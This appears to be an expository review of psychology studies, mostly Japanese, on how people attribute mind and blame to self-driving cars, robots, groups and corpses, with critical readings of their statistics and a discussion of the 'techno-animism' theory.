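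This is strong evidence against the discount. If people treated an AI driver like a human one, they should have held the two taxi passengers equally responsible. But the difference may have little to do with perceived mind. Zhai and colleagues found that participants did not think the occupants of driverless vehicles had more control over the driving, but did expect them to foresee what might happen if they used one. People could expect this because they regard driverless cars as risky, without having any view on whether the AI has intentions.

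Users still receive less blame than drivers. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, compared people who drove a car with people who used an autonomous one, and soldiers who acted themselves with soldiers who left the task to a robot. Participants blamed the drivers and the acting soldiers more. The less involved the human was, the more participants blamed others. Shiraishi's thesis cites a similar finding by Bennett and colleagues (2020), whose participants wrote down whom they blamed for an accident. The more automated the car was, the more they blamed its maker instead of the driver. Handing a task to a machine reduces a person's share of the blame, but by less than handing it to another person.

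Automation may not always reduce the human's responsibility. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people seem to hold the driver mainly responsible when a partly automated car crashes, although drivers struggle to take over when the automation fails. In a scenario experiment in *テクノロジー利用と社会規範*, Taguchi asked participants to judge, as jurors would, an auditor who had missed a fraud. They may have held the auditor more responsible if the auditor had used AI, especially if the fraud involved accounting estimates. One possible reason for the contrast with driverless cars is that auditors still have a duty to check things when they use AI.

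### An AI that keeps to the speed limit

After studying blame, Tanibe studied what people expect of an AI when rules conflict. An earlier experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015) had shown that people can hold robots and humans to different standards. Participants read about a runaway trolley that would kill four people unless someone diverted it, which would kill one other person. They thought it worse for a human to divert the trolley than to do nothing, but for a robot they thought it worse to do nothing.

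In *Public expectations of the judgment of artificial intelligence*, Tanibe expected people to want an AI to follow written rules more strictly than a human would. In January 2023 he surveyed 221 people in Japan who drove at least once a week. They imagined driving on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, where most cars were doing 60 to 65 but the car in front was doing 50. About half read that this car was fully self-driving. The rest read a version that did not mention who was driving, so they would naturally assume a human was.

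The results did not support the main prediction. Participants did not judge the self-driving car significantly more favourably (p = .196) or less unfavourably (p = .329), nor were they significantly more likely to want it to obey the speed limit (p = .760). One of Tanibe's explanations relates to the finding about responsibility. Participants may have assumed that the person in the self-driving car had told it whether to prioritise speed or the law, in which case they were judging a human's decision in both versions.

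An exploratory analysis did find a difference among people who usually match the speed of the traffic around them. Their average favourable rating of the slow car was 3.95 out of 7 if an AI was driving and 3.47 if a human was. People who usually keep to the limit rated both cars at about 4.9. The interaction was only just significant (p = .046) and appeared in only one of three outcomes, so Tanibe did not treat it as confirming his prediction. The people who match the traffic gave the self-driving car a little more credit for obeying the law, but they were just as annoyed with it as with the human driver.

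## Mind perception compared with anthropomorphism: robots, groups and the dead

The robot and car studies all concern people who see minds in machines, but they did not all measure the same thing. One source of confusion is the word "anthropomorphism", which means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions and emotions, to something that is not human. It overlaps with mind perception, but the two are different. A man who names his car and pats the dashboard is anthropomorphising it, even if he thinks it has no mental capacities. A nurse who judges how much pain a newborn feels is perceiving a mind, but this is not anthropomorphism because the newborn is human.

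A questionnaire on mind perception or anthropomorphism may measure a person's general readiness to see human qualities in objects, the mental capacities the person attributes to a particular target, or whether the person believes, on reflection, that the target has a mind. In the 2017 car study, Tanibe and Karasawa measured only general readiness. In the HK-12 experiment, Tanibe and colleagues measured only the capacities participants attributed to one robot. The 2021 accident study comes closer to the second kind of measure, but its questions were about autonomous machines as a class rather than the car in the story. Neither 2017 study included a direct question about whether the machine had a mind. Their results therefore cannot be combined into a single finding about "people who anthropomorphise", because the people who saw pleasure in HK-12 may not be the ones who readily see human qualities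 in objects.

### A scale made for studying doll memorials

The five questions in the 2017 car study came from a scale that Ikeuchi developed in *Animistic thinking in adults* (2010) to study memorial services for dolls. Some Japanese people hold such services when they part with things they have owned for a long time. Ikeuchi surveyed 395 people who had held one for a doll and 204 who had not. The answers fell into three groups: seeing things in nature as gods, objects as part of their owner, and possessions as human. People who had held a service scored higher on animism, as did women and people under 40. Some of those who had held a service felt grief and guilt afterwards, although they had given up the doll by choice.

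The second group of answers includes the idea that a thing contains the mind of its owner or maker. This belief doesn't imply that the thing thinks for itself, but it gives an obvious reason to blame the maker if the thing kills somebody. Tanibe and Karasawa probably took their items from the third group, since the one they quote is about whether people sometimes think that the things around them have humanlike minds. But they defined the tendency as having the same kinds of feelings towards objects as towards people, which is different because a musician can love an old guitar without thinking that it has a mind.

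### When people see a mind

*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, sets out the best-known account of when people anthropomorphise, a theory with three factors. The first is knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, and they apply this knowledge most readily to things that look or move like humans. The second is the wish to understand and predict what happens around them, so people are more likely to explain a machine's behaviour by what it "wants" when it behaves erratically. The third is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to see a companion in a pet or a gadget.

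Dyad completion, which Karasawa's group tested with HK-12, attributes mind perception to a moral event rather than to the target's appearance or the perceiver's needs. It also makes the more specific prediction that helping a robot should make people see more capacity for pleasure in it rather than, say, a better memory, which the three-factor theory does not imply.

The HK-12 experiment allows a rough comparison of the two explanations, though it was not designed for that. If erratic behaviour makes people see a mind, the robot left broken should have scored higher than the repaired one, but participants who imagined repairing the robot saw more capacity for pleasure in it. This slightly favours the moral explanation. The missing test of agency matters here too, because a wish to explain a robot's behaviour should mainly affect how much planning and intention people see in it. The wish for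 company could also explain the result, given the worry described in the repair story.

A moral act is not necessary for people to see a robot as more human. Tanibe and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt in which people did so when the robot's name and place of production marked it as a member of their own group. The two accounts are compatible, because a robot's looks and origin could determine how much mind people see in it at first, and a kind or cruel act could then change the one capacity that the act involves.

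### Clubs and companies

People say that a company "decided" something or is "suffering", even though it doesn't look or move like a human. Earlier research found that when a group has high entitativity, meaning that it seems to be a single thing rather than a collection of individuals, people see more mind in the group and less in its members. But the main study of this trade-off defined mind as planning, intending and thinking, which is only agency. Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, tested whether experience follows the same pattern. Karasawa supervised the research.

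They gave paper questionnaires to 117 students in the Tokyo area. Each student read about a university club and a food manufacturer. Half the students read that both groups were tight-knit, with members who shared goals and met often, while the other half read that both were loosely connected. The students then rated 22 mental capacities, first for the group and then for its individual members, on a scale from 1 to 5.

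| Average rating | Tight-knit club | Loose club | Tight-knit company | Loose company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of the group | 3.54 | 2.40 | 3.85 | 2.62 |
| Agency of its members | 3.36 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Experience of the group | 3.24 | 2.58 | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Experience of its members | 3.60 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.58 |

The tight-knit groups scored higher on both dimensions. Their members scored lower on agency but not significantly lower on experience (p = .231 for the club and .902 for the company). Tanibe and colleagues' explanation was that people look for agency to find out who did something, and one agent is enough to explain one action. People look for experience to find out who was affected, and a recession can hurt a company and all its workers at once.

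The evidence for the trade-off in agency is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. The drop in members' perceived agency was clear for the club (p < .001) but only marginal for the company (p = .068). The stories may explain the difference. The loose club's members each recognise their own challenges and concentrate on improving their skills, which is close to a description of agency, while the loose company's workers mostly just fail to keep each other informed. The researchers admitted that words such as "goal" imply a mind, but discussed this as a problem for the tight-knit groups.

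The researchers also borrowed the idea of an "economy of mind", in which people have a limited amount of mind to attribute. The averages do not fit a literal reading of this idea. People rated the tight-knit company 1.23 points higher in agency than the loose one, but rated its members only 0.21 points lower, so they saw more agency overall. This is closer to the result of the car accident studies, where blaming the AI did not reduce the blame on the maker.

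In the ratings of members, recognising emotions, recognising intentions and communicating formed a third set of capacities, separate from the rest of agency. Members of tight-knit groups scored higher on these, but the stories had described them as meeting and talking more often.

The study shows that people can see a good deal of agency in something without a body. Students even rated the tight-knit company above its own workers on agency. On experience, the members always scored higher than the group. Tight-knit groups' experience scores were slightly above the midpoint of 3, by about two and a half to three standard errors, although the researchers described them as not above it. People may see even this much experience in a group because they associate it with human bodies. The researchers cite Tang and Gray, who found that people see more feeling in a company when its chief executive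 represents it. Unlike a robot or a piece of software, a group is made up of people who feel things.

### The dead before an autopsy

A corpse is the reverse case, because it has a human body but most people would say it can no longer feel anything. Yuko Shiraiwa, Mayu Saito and Karasawa (2019) studied this case because many bereaved families object strongly to forensic autopsies, which Japanese authorities can order without the family's consent. After a Japan Airlines jet crashed in 1985 and killed 520 people, the police officer in charge of identification asked families to accept autopsies, and many fiercely refused. The University of Tokyo's list of Karasawa's publications also includes a 2018 paper with Shiraiwa, based on interviews with families who had faced a forensic autopsy after a fatal road accident.

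Earlier experiments had found that people attribute some experience to the dead, and more if a nurse maliciously harms the body. An autopsy also damages the body, but it is lawful and has a purpose. The researchers predicted that relatives would see more capacity for feeling in a dead man facing an autopsy, and strangers less, because dehumanising him would make the procedure easier for them to accept.

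Ninety students, mostly at the University of Tokyo, read about a 38-year-old man who had slipped off his roof while clearing a gutter and died. In the story, he was either a stranger or a close relative, and his body was about to either go home or undergo an autopsy, in which doctors would cut into the body and head and examine each organ. Participants rated him from 1 to 5 on eleven capacities for experience.

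Contrary to both predictions about relatives and strangers, whether the man was a relative made no significant difference, either in general or to the effect of the autopsy. The researchers did find a difference between women and men. Women gave him an average of 3.92 if his body was going home and 3.06 if he faced an autopsy, while men gave him about 3.05 either way.

Shiraiwa, Saito and Karasawa conclude that news of the autopsy made women dehumanise the dead man, perhaps as a defence against their own empathy. The evidence is thin. They had predicted that women would see more mind in the dead, but not that only women would react to the autopsy. The interaction between gender and autopsy was marginal (p = .06), and there were only 38 women. The researchers call the drop among women significant in one place but give its p-value as .06 in another. The printed F(1, 65) = 4.85 corresponds to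 a p-value of about .03. Doubling that to correct for two comparisons would give .06, but they mention no correction.

Another, more mundane explanation than dehumanisation is that a description of doctors removing organs reminds readers that the man is dead, and dead people do not feel pain. The eleven answers agreed almost perfectly with one another (a reliability of .98, where 1 is the maximum), so participants were in effect answering one question, whether a dead man can feel anything. The autopsy story may have made "no" the more obvious answer.

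The authors doubt that real families would react this way. Students who read that a relative has died do not grieve, and they probably answered as outsiders. If the result holds up, the experiment suggests that people can see more or less of a mind in the same human body depending on what is about to happen to it. The result does not count against dyad completion, since a lawful autopsy may look neither morally good nor bad.

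### What the ratings measure

The obvious answer about a corpse points to a problem with asking about capacities. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) argue in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* that such questions measure what people know rather than their impressions. Someone who meets a lifelike android may have a strong impression that it is hungry, but will remember that it is a machine and say no if asked whether it can feel hunger.

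They therefore tried a questionnaire that does not mention most of these capacities. Five hundred Japanese people rated seven targets, including a baby, a tree, a communication robot and a god, on scales between opposites such as "cold" and "warm" or "irrational" and "rational". The same people also answered the 18 questions from the Harvard survey. The adjective ratings had two main dimensions, emotion and intelligence. Emotion correlated with experience at .80, and intelligence correlated with agency at .75.

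This supports the two-dimension model but weakens the criticism. If knowledge strongly distorted answers about robots, the robot should have been in a different place on the two maps, but Takahashi and colleagues report that every target was in a similar place on both. The adjectives may not avoid the problem either, because rating a robot as "mechanical" or "humanlike" also draws on knowledge.

Whether people believe a robot has a mind is a separate question. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which a total of 967 participants met or watched the same humanoid robot, Ray, while a hidden person controlled it. Participants rated Ray's capacities on a seven-point scale and then said, yes or no, whether it had a mind.

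Altogether, 516 of those asked (53%) said that Ray had a mind. Yet in all six studies, the average rating of Ray's capacity for emotion was below 4, the neutral point. In the first study, 70% said that Ray had a mind, but the average emotion rating was 2.68. Even if everyone who said no had chosen the lowest possible rating, those who said yes would have averaged only about 3.4. Many people evidently think that something can have a mind without being able to feel much.

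The ratings and the belief were still related. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point for emotion multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance to 64%. The multiplier was 1.40 for basic capacities such as moving independently, and ratings of social and moral abilities made no significant difference. Koban and Banks point out that people may have first decided that Ray had a mind and then rated its emotions to match. The question also left "mind" undefined, so some participants may have meant only that Ray could process information. A higher pleasure rating for HK-12 therefore does not show that more people believed the robot had a mind.

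People's moral judgments about an entity can also differ from how much mind they see in it. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 people rate 26 AI systems and other entities. Participants attributed little experience to the AI systems, and overall rated their agency between that of inanimate objects and ants. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But they held a Tesla in full self-driving mode as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

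This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people assign responsibility according to perceived agency, unless the Tesla's agency score was far above that of other AI systems. People who rate an AI's responsibility may be thinking of its maker, which is the explanation Tanibe and Karasawa gave for their first car study. AI systems have become much more capable since these ratings, so the agency scores in particular may be out of date.

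### Souls in Japanese robots

Nearly all of Karasawa's participants in these studies were in Japan, where, according to a popular theory, people see souls in machines. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), traces this "techno-animism" to a 1973 lecture by the scholar Tadao Umesao, who mentioned New Year decorations on cars and rice-cake offerings to televisions. Its supporters say that Shinto or Buddhism taught the Japanese to see spirits in nature, that they now see them in machines too, and that this makes them friendlier to robots than Westerners are. Other popular examples are funerals for the robot dog AIBO and the family register that the city of Nanto gave to Paro, a robot seal.

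Kureha separates seeing a soul in a thing from being friendly to it. In Japanese folklore, old tools that acquire souls sometimes curse their owners. In one study, children mistreated a robot even though they saw it as humanlike. Two surveys provide some evidence for the first half of the theory: Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish or American students to say that lifeless things can have souls.

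The evidence that Japanese people are especially friendly to robots is much weaker. In an online survey of seven countries, Americans, not the Japanese, had the most positive attitudes to robots. Another study found Japanese and European students equally positive. In a third, Japanese university staff were more positive than American staff on a questionnaire, but a test of automatic associations found no difference. The main exception is that in two studies, Japanese people liked humanlike robots more than Europeans did. Kureha notes that the theory does not explain this difference, since it is supposed to apply to machines of every shape.

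Kureha also doubts that ancient tradition is the cause, and Ikeuchi's results give another reason for doubt. If animism were a fading inheritance from Shinto, older people should score higher, but people under 40 scored higher instead. Ikeuchi suggested that video games and other media were responsible.

Studies of Japanese people alone cannot show whether culture affects how people perceive minds. Takahashi and colleagues' respondents saw more agency in robots and supercomputers than in an adult human, unlike those in the Harvard survey, and the researchers suggested a cultural difference. But the surveys were nine years apart, and the Harvard respondents saw a picture and description of one babbling robot, while the Japanese respondents saw only the words "communication robot" and "super computer". The HK-12 observers are also hard to compare with those in the earlier American research,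 who read about harm instead of help. Tanibe and colleagues wondered whether their third set of capacities, recognising and communicating with others, reflects a Japanese view of the self as part of a group, and said that testing this would require Western participants.
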